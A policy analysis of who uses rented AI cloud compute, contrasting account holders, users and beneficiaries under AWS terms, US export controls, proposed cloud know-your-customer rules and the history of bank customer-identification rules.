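# Account Holders and Actual Users of Rented AI Compute: Whom Should Verification Reach?

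## Who is the customer when AI compute is rented, and who is the user?

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over a network. A provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns buildings full of machines, and customers pay to run programs on them remotely. In its most basic form, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processors, storage and network connections and runs its own software on them. Much AI work is done this way. The chips suited to it, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's, are expensive and often scarce, and training a large model can occupy thousands of them for weeks, after which the developer may not need so many. The industry calls the processing power these chips supply "compute". The chips stay in a rack in Virginia or Malaysia while the customer sends in data and instructions and receives the results.

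Someone who buys a computer usually uses it or knows who does, but this is less often true of someone who rents compute through an account. The account holder is the person or organisation that contracts with the provider and pays the bill. The user is the individual who signs in or submits work under the account. The beneficiary is whoever the work is for. A graduate student who trains her own model and pays with her own card fills all three roles. When a company or university rents compute, different people or organisations fill them, and the provider has normally checked only the account holder.

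### From the contract to the chip

A hypothetical American drug company wants to train a model on GPUs rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. An employee has to open the account. Under the June 2026 version of AWS's standard customer agreement, the contract takes effect when that employee clicks an acceptance button or starts using the service. By doing either, the employee also vouches that they have authority to bind the company. The account needs a valid email address and means of payment. In its sign-up instructions, AWS also asks for contact details, a billing address and a telephone number, to which it sends a code. AWS labels this last step "Identity verification", but the code only establishes that somebody has the phone. Some accounts based in India go through a further check. Activation typically takes minutes.

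In the same instructions, AWS recommends that businesses use a shared company mailbox rather than a named employee's email address, so that the firm keeps control of the account when people leave or change jobs. This is sensible, but it means that the address on file may not identify a particular person.

Every new AWS account begins with a single login, called the root user, which has complete control over the account. AWS urges customers to keep it for rare tasks and to set up an administrator for daily work. The administrator creates logins and, as AWS's *IAM identities and credentials* explains, grants each one the permissions its work requires. AWS also allows a larger firm to manage its people through an outside identity provider instead, typically the system that already holds its staff's usernames and passwords. Either way, the drug company's engineer gets her access from her own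 IT department and does not have to identify herself to Amazon.

The user may not start the job by hand. Scripts launch long training runs, save their progress and restart them after a crash. A script needs its own credential, an access key, which is in effect a password for software. AWS advises customers to use temporary credentials rather than passwords and keys that last indefinitely, but it allows both. The security company BeyondTrust notes that a user entry in an AWS account may correspond to a person, an application or another automated process. The login that submits a job can therefore belong to a program, and finding the person behind it may depend on how well the customer keeps its own records. The AWS customer agreement forbids customers from passing credentials to others, but it lets them disclose private keys to agents and subcontractors working on their behalf.

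The party that wants the trained model is at the far end of the chain. In the example, this is the drug company itself, but a consultancy trains models for clients, and a subsidiary may train them for its parent. The sign-up form has no question about who this party is. AWS also commits not to access or use what customers store and process except as needed to run the service or obey the law, so it would not ordinarily learn this from the customer's files. A distributor can be an extra party at the near end. In AWS's distribution programme, a customer joins its account to a management account that an authorised distributor designates.

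The provider holds the account holder responsible for all these people. Under the AWS agreement, the customer is responsible for everything that happens in its account, authorised or not, whether an employee, a contractor or a stranger did it. If the customer learns that an end user is breaking the rules, it must cut that person off immediately. The customer alone is responsible for complying with trade law in its use of the service. It also warrants that neither it nor anyone who owns or controls it is on a government list of sanctioned or restricted parties, but it gives no such warranty about the people with logins. This arrangement works well for collecting an unpaid bill or settling who pays for a lawsuit, but it does not identify the person using the service.

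These are one company's standard terms. A customer that wants thousands of the newest chips will probably negotiate with a sales team that learns much more, though mostly about the customer's business. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that providers are well placed to verify customers because they already collect so much information about them, some of it for billing. That is fair for customers, but billing gives a provider no reason to learn the names of a customer's engineers.

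Proposals for stricter checks have mostly kept the same focus. A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires a provider to establish and verify who its customer is. The practice comes from finance, where it was meant to catch money laundering and terrorist funding. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a version for sellers of large-scale compute in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The provider would check the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form and status, and, in general terms, what it wants the compute for. Where relevant, the provider would also look into sublessors, the parties to whom the customer re-rents the capacity. This extends the check one step down the chain, from one organisation to another.

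*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) seems to go further. Providers would log all access against unique user identities and would have to refuse compute above a set threshold to anyone unverified. But the "users" in that proposal also document their AI projects and confirm that they comply with safety regulations, which suggests that they are companies. It is hard to tell whether an engineer would have to prove her identity or only her employer would. This ambiguity is common, and it also appears in export rules. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires certain applicants for chip-export licences to list their "remote end users" in China and several other countries, along with those whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. The reference to parent companies implies that an end user can be a company rather than the person who logs in.

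### Why governments care who uses the chips

The hardware that helps design a drug can also help design a weapon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls civilian and dual-use exports, gives this as its reason for concern in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS argues that enough advanced chips in one place can train and run models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples range from weapons of mass destruction to cyber-espionage and disinformation.

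BIS works through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine what goods, software and technology may go to which countries, for which purposes and to whom. Starting in 2022, it used them to restrict shipments of high-end GPUs to China and some other countries. Customers in those countries could not receive the chips, but they could generally still use them over a network if the chips were in the United States or in a third country to which they could be shipped without a licence, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) says this gap led to the growth of a business in which data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East sold GPU time to companies in places like China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China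 from indirect access* (2026), one such seller, Singapore-based Megaspeed, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in the region, and American authorities have been investigating it on the separate suspicion that it diverted Nvidia chips to China. The BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts part of the rental trade.

Some advocates of AI regulation want to know who uses large amounts of compute so that governments can supervise or halt the training of the most capable models, a goal that has little to do with China. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes customer checks in such a mechanism, so that only verified and approved parties could get the compute that frontier training needs. A regulator with that aim has to know who is training what, and has much less need to know anyone's nationality.

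Nationality, on the other hand, matters a great deal in export law, which classifies people and companies differently. The term "foreign person" broadly covers any organisation not set up under US law and any individual who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. A green-card holder born in Beijing is therefore not a foreign person, but her colleague on a work visa is. The distinction matters under the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country.

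The countries of greatest concern here are those in Country Group D:5 of the EAR, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as the countries under a US arms embargo. China is one of them, and for export purposes that includes Hong Kong; the chip rules add Macau. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporting advanced chips to a firm requires a licence if the firm or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, even if the firm operates elsewhere.

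### Four cases

Four invented cases show how the account holder, the user and the beneficiary can come apart.

| Case | Account holder | User | User's location | User's nationality | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | US company | Its employee, on a work visa | United States | Chinese | The US company |
| B | US company | Its contractor | Shanghai | Chinese | The US company |
| C | US university | A professor's outside collaborator | Abroad | Foreign; country varies | The joint project, and so perhaps the collaborator's own institution |
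| D | US shell company | Whoever the foreign firm chooses | Anywhere, probably abroad | Any | The foreign firm, which the provider does not know about |

In case A, a Chinese national trains a model for the American company that employs her. The provider's customer is an American company with an American billing address, and her login looks like everyone else's. Her employer knows who she is because it had to check her papers before hiring her. She is legally a foreign person, but whether that matters when she only uses a chip depends on the scope of the deemed-export rule.

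The contractor in case B also works for an American company, but from China. The chips he uses may be in Virginia, and only his instructions and whatever the company lets him download cross the Pacific. The AWS agreement expressly allows for subcontractors who hold a customer's keys. He is listed in the table as a Chinese citizen, but an American living in Shanghai could hold the same contract, and the provider could not tell the two apart because it has only the account holder's details on file. The company may know him less well than the employer in case A knows its engineer, particularly if it found him through an agency.

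Case C is the loosest of the four. The university holds the account, a professor has free use of part of it, and she lets in a colleague abroad who works for neither the university nor any company known to the provider. If the university's administrator creates a login for the colleague, there is at least a record that he exists. If the professor lends him her own password, the record shows her name, and she has probably broken the provider's terms, since the exception for agents and subcontractors covers private keys and does not obviously fit a co-author. A collaborator in Tehran also raises sanctions questions that one in Toronto does not. The benefit is shared, as it usually is in joint research.

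All three arrangements may be ordinary and lawful. Companies employ foreign engineers and hire contractors overseas, and academics work with colleagues in other countries. Any of the three could break a rule, depending on what technology the user receives and where the user is, but none of them depends on hiding anything. If asked who was using the account and for whom, the account holder could answer truthfully or at least find out. The answer can also change while the logins stay the same. The contractor in Shanghai might start running jobs for a second client on the American company's account, and the company would then be paying for work done for a client it had never heard of.

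In Case D, the shell company exists to hide from the provider who wants the chips. Its credentials may be genuine, such as a certificate of incorporation, a working payment card and a working phone number. It would pass the sign-up checks and could produce most of the documents on Egan and Heim's list, though it would have to lie about its purpose and any sublessor. Because it is organised under US law, it is not a foreign person. If the firm behind it is headquartered in China and owns the shares, BIS's ultimate parent test applies, provided that someone traces the ownership. If a friendly third party holds the shares instead, the foreign firm may not appear as a parent. Reselling the service to that firm would breach the AWS agreement, but the provider can object only if it discovers the resale.

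Checking individual users might not expose the shell either, because it could hire American citizens in Ohio to run every job and send the finished model abroad. A provider that checked passports would then scrutinize the engineer in case A and the contractor in case B but let the shell in case D through.

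## How often do people other than the account holder use rented compute, and what is known about it?

Nobody has counted how often people other than the account holder use rented compute, and there are no figures for the ordinary arrangements in cases A, B and C. Most of the published evidence is about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad in their own names, so the account holder and the user belong to the same organisation. Prosecutors and security companies have also documented impostors, thieves and fake customers, but few of them seem to have wanted large amounts of computing power.

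### Chinese companies renting openly

The best-documented rentals were not secret. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that trained financial and scientific AI systems on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Wall Street Journal reported the arrangement in November 2025. A month later Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, signed a $1.2 billion deal to use 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants Congress to restrict such deals, identified the provider as Datasection in a letter to senators, citing Barron's.

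ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has planned a larger arrangement, in which it would use a cluster owned and run by a company called Aolani Cloud. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, the cluster would have 500 racks of 72 chips each and cost around $2.5 billion, and Nvidia did not object. Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time and had been leasing older Nvidia chips to ByteDance since February 2025, so ByteDance was probably already its main customer.

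These rentals were legal under US law when Tan wrote in May 2026. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was still working out how the trade operated. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that by 12 November, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent capacity abroad before Washington tightened the rules, which it did within days.

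A check on the account holder would have identified ByteDance, Tencent and INF Tech, although there was no rule to enforce. A check on users would have added little. The provider already had ByteDance's name on the contract, and a user check would have added a list of its engineers, some of whom may have been neither Chinese nor in China.

iFlytek is less clear. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing the Financial Times, told senators that this Chinese AI company, which the United States has sanctioned over human rights, had used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. If iFlytek signed in its own name, a check on the account holder would have caught it. If another company signed on its behalf, only a check that reached the user or the beneficiary could have done so.

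Chinese companies have also rented compute inside the United States. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle and that the state-owned carrier China Telecom had sought a similar deal with other providers. In these cases too, the company's name would have been enough. Much less is known about this trade in the United States than about the one in Southeast Asia. Tan suspects that Chinese firms prefer to rent elsewhere because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily in the United States.

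### The estimate of 670,000 chips

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, covers a bill that would give BIS clear authority over cloud services. For the trade as a whole, it notes that renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s would increase China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60 percent. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of compute. They divide another chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, so a newer B200 counts as roughly two and a half H100s.

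The estimate IAPS cites comes from King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which tries to find an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025, a total that the research group Epoch AI had estimated from revenue statements and earnings calls. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left about 16 million, and then the capacity set aside for leading American AI labs, which left 11 million. A closer look at the smaller buyers lowered the figure to about 9 million. This is all the compute that was available for commercial rent, so Chinese firms could have rented that much only if nobody else rented any.

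The lower bound, based on rentals that journalists had reported, is 670,000, about 7 percent of the upper bound. King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower bound if the reports are accurate, while IAPS treats it as a minimum. The method supports neither claim very firmly, because press reports miss deals that nobody leaked and include clusters that have not been built yet.

Two other estimates are higher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster or group of data centres, added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, which is necessarily a guess, and ran a simulation that drew repeatedly from those ranges. The largest source of uncertainty is a ByteDance cluster that Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia. The Institute for Progress,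 another Washington think tank, put remote access at 1 million for 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian-language news report. King and ChinaTalk both depend on press coverage of what are probably many of the same clusters, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The 60 percent figure is even less certain, because it depends on how much compute China has without renting. King's numbers imply about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's imply about 1.8 million, counting smuggled chips, and the Institute for Progress's later figures imply about 3.6 million. The 670,000 rented chips would add about 37 percent to ChinaTalk's total and about 19 percent to the Institute for Progress's.

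ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese firms can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of signal delays over long distances. This is not very convincing, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one site, and Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 chips smuggled into China through 2025. This figure does not measure renting, since people who physically have the chips can use them without a cloud account.

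### Megaspeed and other go-betweens

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice Departments took the unusual step of describing an open investigation into Megaspeed, the Singapore company already mentioned as a seller of computing power to Chinese customers. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Commerce began looking into possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

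Megaspeed's rental business was fairly open. ReporterWorld's *Nvidia chip network* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Megaspeed told Nvidia the Chinese technology group Alibaba was an anchor customer. In November 2023 Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme, which gave it priority in buying the newest chips. It then installed servers in Malaysia and legally rented them to Alibaba. Megaspeed and Nvidia therefore both knew that the account holder was Alibaba. Checking the account holder would have told them nothing new, and checking Alibaba's engineers would only have confirmed the name.

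The alleged crime, reported by the Journal, is that some of the servers later went to a technology company in Shanghai, in violation of export controls. Inspecting the data centre might catch this, but checking account holders or users would not, because a server removed from the data centre is no longer tied to an account with the provider. Megaspeed maintains that its business is lawful. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role. The investigation of the company and six other people continues.

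Chinese institutions have also used other intermediaries to reach American providers. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through the cloud. This matches the number in a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, published in August 2024. Four of the institutions in that review named AWS as the provider but went through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University, for instance, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips.

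Here, a check on the account holder could have stopped at the intermediary. That would be enough to enforce a rule against all Chinese customers, but not one aimed at particular universities or military suppliers. A check on the user would have led to the university if the people signing in had given their real employer. The sums were small, though. At commercial prices, $28,000 pays for some experiments but is far less than the cost of training a leading model.

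### Workers hired under false identities

In the North Korean cases, the account holder is deceived about its own staff. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad, often under the names of real Americans, to earn money for the state. In July 2025 an Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers. She kept the employers' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. According to the US Justice Department, her scheme reached 309 American companies, used the stolen identities of 68 people and brought in more than $17 million.

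A cloud provider that checked those 309 companies would have found that all of them were genuine. A check on each worker might have caught some of the impostors, particularly if it compared a live face with the photograph on a document. It would probably not have caught Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, an American citizen from Maryland who received a 15-month sentence in December 2025. Vong showed his own driving licence and passport in a video interview with a Virginia software company, got the job, and let a man in Shenyang, China, do the work. The Justice Department counted at least 13 companies that had hired him in this way and paid over $970,000. Only a check weeks later that the same person was doing the work could have exposed the arrangement.

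These workers could use whatever their employers let them use, which at some companies would include rented GPUs. But the prosecutions concern wages, stolen data and stolen cryptocurrency, and no published case appears to involve a large training run. In the case closest to export control, which the Justice Department described in June 2025, somebody abroad used a remote worker's laptop to open files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the files were marked as subject to military export restrictions. The intruder took technical data, which the law would have protected even if no cloud provider had been involved.

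### Stolen credentials and false accounts

A thief with a stolen password or access key has no relationship with the account holder. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models at the victims' expense. It calculated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day in the worst case. Microsoft sued a group over a similar scheme in December 2024. The group had collected customers' exposed credentials and sold access to Microsoft's AI services to others, who used the services to make harmful images. Microsoft later named members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

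The account holders in these cases were real customers, so checking them again would not have prevented the thefts. Checking each user's identity at enrolment would have failed too, because the thief uses the credentials of someone who has already passed. A check at every sign-in might work for people, but it is harder to apply to the access keys that programs use, since no person is present. Theft is also a poor way to train a large model, because someone would notice the bill for thousands of chips running for weeks.

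Chinese developers have also used American AI without renting chips. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once. That November, a joint inquiry involving House Homeland Security Committee (2026) staff found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Institute for Progress names distillation as a key reason the best Chinese models trail American ones by only about six and a half months, despite a roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute. China has rejected the accusations.

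In this scheme, the account holder is the false party. Requiring identity documents, as some AI companies now do for certain customers, would have stopped many of the accounts or at least made each one more expensive, but it would not have stopped accounts that real people opened and handed over. A separate check on users would have the same problem, and it would be harder to apply because a program was probably sending most of the questions. The 24,000 accounts are evidence that determined firms can get past weak sign-up checks in bulk. However, the accounts provided answers from a finished model and no control over the chips, so their number does not indicate how much raw compute anyone obtained.

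### The missing count

No one has published figures on how many foreign employees, contractors or academic collaborators run large AI workloads through American accounts, or how much compute they use. The estimate of 670,000 chips covers only those rented by companies based in China, so it excludes chips used by the people in cases A, B and C, whose account holders are American. It would count chips used by a Canadian who works for ByteDance in Singapore, because her employer rents them, but not chips used by a Chinese doctoral student training a model on a Boston university's account.

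The criminal cases are no better as a measure of how often people other than the account holder use rented compute. Prosecutors found 309 employers in the Chapman case because they were investigating fraud, and nobody knows how many of those employers rented GPUs or gave the impostors access to them. Lawful use, such as an engineer on a visa training a model for her employer, does not appear in indictments, tender documents or leaked contracts.

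The information needed for a count is also split between organizations. Employers and universities know their people's immigration status, and the cloud provider knows which login started which job, if the logins are separate. Somebody would have to match these records, decide how large a workload must be to matter, and choose whether to count by citizenship or by the narrower legal category of foreign person. The providers have not published even a simpler number, the share of their compute that serves firms headquartered in China. ChinaTalk asked all four big American cloud companies for that figure, and none would give it.

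Such use is probably common, given how many foreign nationals work and study in American AI. A university could measure its own share by comparing job logs from its computing cluster and cloud accounts with its staff and student records, but none seems to have published the result.

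## How far do customer-identification rules look behind the account holder?

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule on whom American cloud providers must identify. BIS does not appear to have finalized it, but the proposal is still the most detailed official American explanation of who counts as a cloud provider's customer.

The rule originated in Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (White House, 2021), which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. Foreign attackers were renting American servers for their operations and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain records, and foreign resellers made them even harder to trace. The order directed the Commerce Department to draft regulations requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account.

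The order defines an account as "a formal business relationship established to provide IaaS products to a person". When the drug company's administrator creates a username for an engineer, Amazon's only business relationship is still with the drug company, so the engineer has a login but not an account. The order also mentions foreign persons acting as a "lessee or sub-lessee", but the engineer is not a sub-lessee, because an employee works for the account holder rather than renting capacity from it.

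In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI also directed Commerce to require that providers make their foreign resellers check customers too, and that providers report foreign persons who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

### Customers, resellers and owners

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combines the two orders in one proposed rule. Its preamble refers to verifying "foreign users", but the definitions that would bind providers are narrower. A customer is any individual or organisation that contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account, and a foreign customer is one that is not a "US person". The proposal departs from export law by counting anyone located in the United States as a US person, along with citizens, permanent residents and organisations set up under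 US law. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in Seattle would therefore be a US person under the proposal but a foreign person under the EAR.

A foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account to resell some or all of the service. The American provider would have to ensure that each of its foreign resellers ran its own identification programme, and to drop within 30 days any reseller that it knew had not fixed its failings. American resellers would count as providers themselves. Each seller would thus check its own buyer, and the checks would stop at the last buyer under contract.

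When the customer is an organisation, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own or control at least 25 percent of it or exercise substantial control over it. BIS left "substantial control" undefined and asked the public what it should mean.

An employee or contractor will normally meet neither the ownership test nor the substantial-control test. At most four people can each own a quarter of a company, and an engineer with a few thousand shares is unlikely to be one of them. Substantial control is vaguer, but it concerns control over the customer, so it shouldn't cover an administrator merely because they hold the root login to the company's cloud account. That administrator can control everything in the account without having any say in what the company does.

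In a small firm, the same people may own the business and train its models. If a Canadian founder in Toronto holds 30 percent of a Delaware start-up, the provider would have to verify him as an owner but would not need to know whether he ever signs in. A university has no shareholders, so its beneficial owners would presumably be the people who run it.

### What the provider would collect

The provider would obtain a name, a street address, payment details, an email address and a telephone number from each foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner. BIS left out national identification numbers, which the executive order had listed, because public feedback had persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome.

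Two other items relate more closely to the person actually using the account. The customer would state the locations from which it would use the service. The provider would also record the IP addresses (the network addresses of the connecting computers) used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each connection. This log might show where and when someone signed in, but not who it was.

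Providers would seldom have to keep this log for an American company. According to the preamble, they would collect basic data from every customer and verify only the foreign ones. The rule text is more lenient, because the rest of the rule does not apply to an account opened for a customer's use once the provider has determined that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons.

A provider could verify identity through documents or other means, as long as it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. If these methods failed or left it in doubt about an organisation, it would seek information about individuals connected with the account, including signatories (the people authorised to act for the organisation). Even then, the aim would be to establish whether the organisation was what it claimed to be.

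In its cost estimate, BIS allowed about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, for each new account under the rule, whether one person or 500 would use the account. This gives an idea of how thorough a check BIS had in mind. The Commerce Secretary could excuse a provider from the identification duties if the provider had a good enough programme for detecting abuse.

### Reports on large training runs

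The reporting duty goes further than the identity check, because it covers the beneficiary of the work. A provider would have to tell Commerce within 15 days about any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in the training of a large model with dangerous cyber capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities. BIS intended to set the technical conditions separately, possibly including a compute threshold. In one BIS example, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign company, and the deal becomes reportable once the US company has reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions.

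The report would identify the foreign customer or its foreign beneficial owner, but would not have to name the engineers running the job. It would also give the origin of the training request, the estimated number of operations in the training run, the run's expected dates and the main type of chip. It would cover the protection of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. The provider would have to disclose any insider incident in the previous four years that had led to unauthorised access to weights or source code.

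All this depends on what the provider knows. BIS borrowed its definition of knowledge from the EAR, under which a company "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no excuse. A provider that had good reason to think an American consultancy was training a model for a client in Shenzhen could not ignore that possibility. Without such a reason, the provider would have nothing to report and might have no duty to investigate, since the exemption for accounts held and used by US persons also covers the reporting duty.

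### The four cases under the proposal

In case A, the Chinese engineer on a work visa uses the account of the American company that employs her. The company is a US person and she does not own or control it, so the provider would have no reason to ask about her. The provider would not have to verify her even if she opened her own account, because she is in the United States.

Whether the contractor in case B would be checked depends on whose account he used. If he opened his own from Shanghai, he would be a foreign customer, and the provider would need his address, his payment details and a record of his connections. If he signed in to his American client's account from the same desk, the provider would need none of this. The reporting duty would not cover him either, because he is training the model for an American company. If he started running large jobs for a second, foreign client, that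 work would be for a foreign person, but the provider would have to learn this before it could report it.

The professor's collaborator in case C is also outside the definition of customer. Giving an outsider part of its account probably doesn't make the university a reseller, even though the definition of an IaaS product includes free offerings. A reseller account is one established so that its holder can offer the service to others, and most universities open theirs for research. If the joint project trained a large enough model partly for the collaborator's institution abroad, the training might be reportable, again if the provider knew.

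The proposal would make the most difference in case D, because it would require the shell company to name the individuals behind it, which ordinary sign-up does not. An honest answer would reveal a foreign owner or controller and bring the account under the rule, but a shell company set up to deceive is unlikely to give one. It could name an American who holds all the shares on paper, and only the duty of "reasonable due diligence" would then require the provider to look further. But the substantial-control test covers a foreigner who owns nothing and gives all the orders, so the shell company would have to lie to hide him, and a false statement to the Commerce Department under the rule would be an offence. The rule is harder to apply to a widely held foreign parent, because beneficial owners must be individuals. If nobody owns a quarter of the parent, the provider would have to decide which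 of the parent's executives substantially controls the American subsidiary.

### What became of the proposal

The Commerce Department asked for views on the general idea in September 2021 and received 21 comments. Some warned that skilled attackers would evade identity checks, and most expected the checks to burden providers. Others wanted providers free to concentrate on risky customers. BIS summarises these comments in the 2024 proposal and mentions arguments about foreign subsidiaries, privacy law and cost, but none about the people who use a customer's account. The second comment period, on the proposal itself, closed on 29 April 2024.

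President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but his own 2021 order still stands. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the emergency underlying that order for another year from April 2026. BIS could therefore still finish the basic identity check. The reports on large training runs and the specific duties for foreign resellers came from the revoked order and would need a new legal basis, so the proposal has lost the one part that reached the beneficiary.

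### The banks' argument over signatories

The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared the cloud programme to those that banks have had for many years. The two are closely alike, and the banks had already argued over whether to check the people who use an account. In 2001, section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act required financial institutions to verify the identity of anyone seeking to open an account. In July 2002, the Treasury and the banking regulators published a draft rule, *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, and Credit Unions* (Treasury Department, 2002).

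The draft defined a bank's customer broadly, as any person seeking to open an account and any signatory on it, so an employee with signing authority over a corporate account would have counted. The bank would also have had to verify any signatory the company added later. The draft text, as GovInfo reproduces it, exempted only people whom the bank had already verified and whose identity it still had no reason to doubt.

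The regulators received about 500 comments on the draft and a parallel one for credit unions, private banks and trust companies that had no federal functional regulator. Most came from banks and their trade associations. The final rule, the Treasury Department's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions*, sets out the objections to checking signatories. Many signatories were employees of firms with corporate accounts. A business might have a long, changing list of them, and each would have to give personal details to their employer's bank. They were rarely present when the firm opened the account, and the bank could not easily check them from a distance because the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally prevented it from obtaining a credit report on someone who was not a party to the transaction.

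Credit card issuers also objected that the draft would have treated every authorised user of a card as a customer. They would still not know who was using the card, they said, because people can shop by telephone or online with somebody else's. They preferred to rely on their existing fraud filters. A few banks, however, said they already verified signatories, so the check was feasible for some.

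The regulators gave way. The Treasury Department's *Transactions and Customer Identification Programs* (2003), the final text published in the Federal Register on 9 May 2003, defines a customer as a person who opens a new account. The regulators reasoned that checking every signatory would divert banks' effort from customers who were harder to identify. They also declined to make banks identify the people behind certain accounts. If a trust opens an account, the bank identifies the trust and normally need not verify its beneficiaries. If a broker deposits clients' money, the bank identifies the broker.

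The regulators kept one exception. A bank must decide in advance when it will seek information about individuals with authority or control over an organisation's account, including signatories, but only for cases where it cannot otherwise verify who the organisation is. The regulators had in mind, for example, a company created in a country that the United States had named as a primary money laundering concern. This provision is still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, and BIS's clause on signatories in the cloud proposal follows it almost word for word.

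### Owners' immigration status

A rule codified in 2016 also requires banks to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed changes to that rule on 17 November 2026. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), one change would add to the rule an existing exemption that spares banks from collecting the same information each time a company opens another account. Another would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of an owner's Social Security number. The tax authority issues these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number.

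Third, FinCEN would confirm that a bank may ask about immigration status and permission to work if other risk factors justify it. The proposal carries out an executive order that links illicit finance to unlawful immigration. FDIC (2026), the agency that insures bank deposits, welcomed the proposal and said it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. WilmerHale advises banks to be careful, because Congress, the states or a later administration may examine why they asked. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

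In 2003, the regulators rejected a definition of "US person" that would have included resident foreigners, partly because bank staff would then have had to tell immigration categories apart. FinCEN's proposal moves somewhat in the other direction, but only for owners. If the employer in case A opened a bank account, the proposal would support questions about a founder with a 30 percent stake but would add nothing about the engineer.

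The question would also be the wrong one for export control. The engineer would pass because she has permission to work, even though she would still be a foreign person under the EAR. An undocumented cook from Guatemala would fail despite having no connection to advanced chips.

### When a bank must look at its customer's customers

Banking law requires banks to look behind the account holder in one setting, the payable-through account. A foreign bank holds this kind of account at an American bank and lets its own customers write cheques or make payments from it directly. A depositor at a small offshore bank can therefore use the American banking system without dealing with an American bank's staff.

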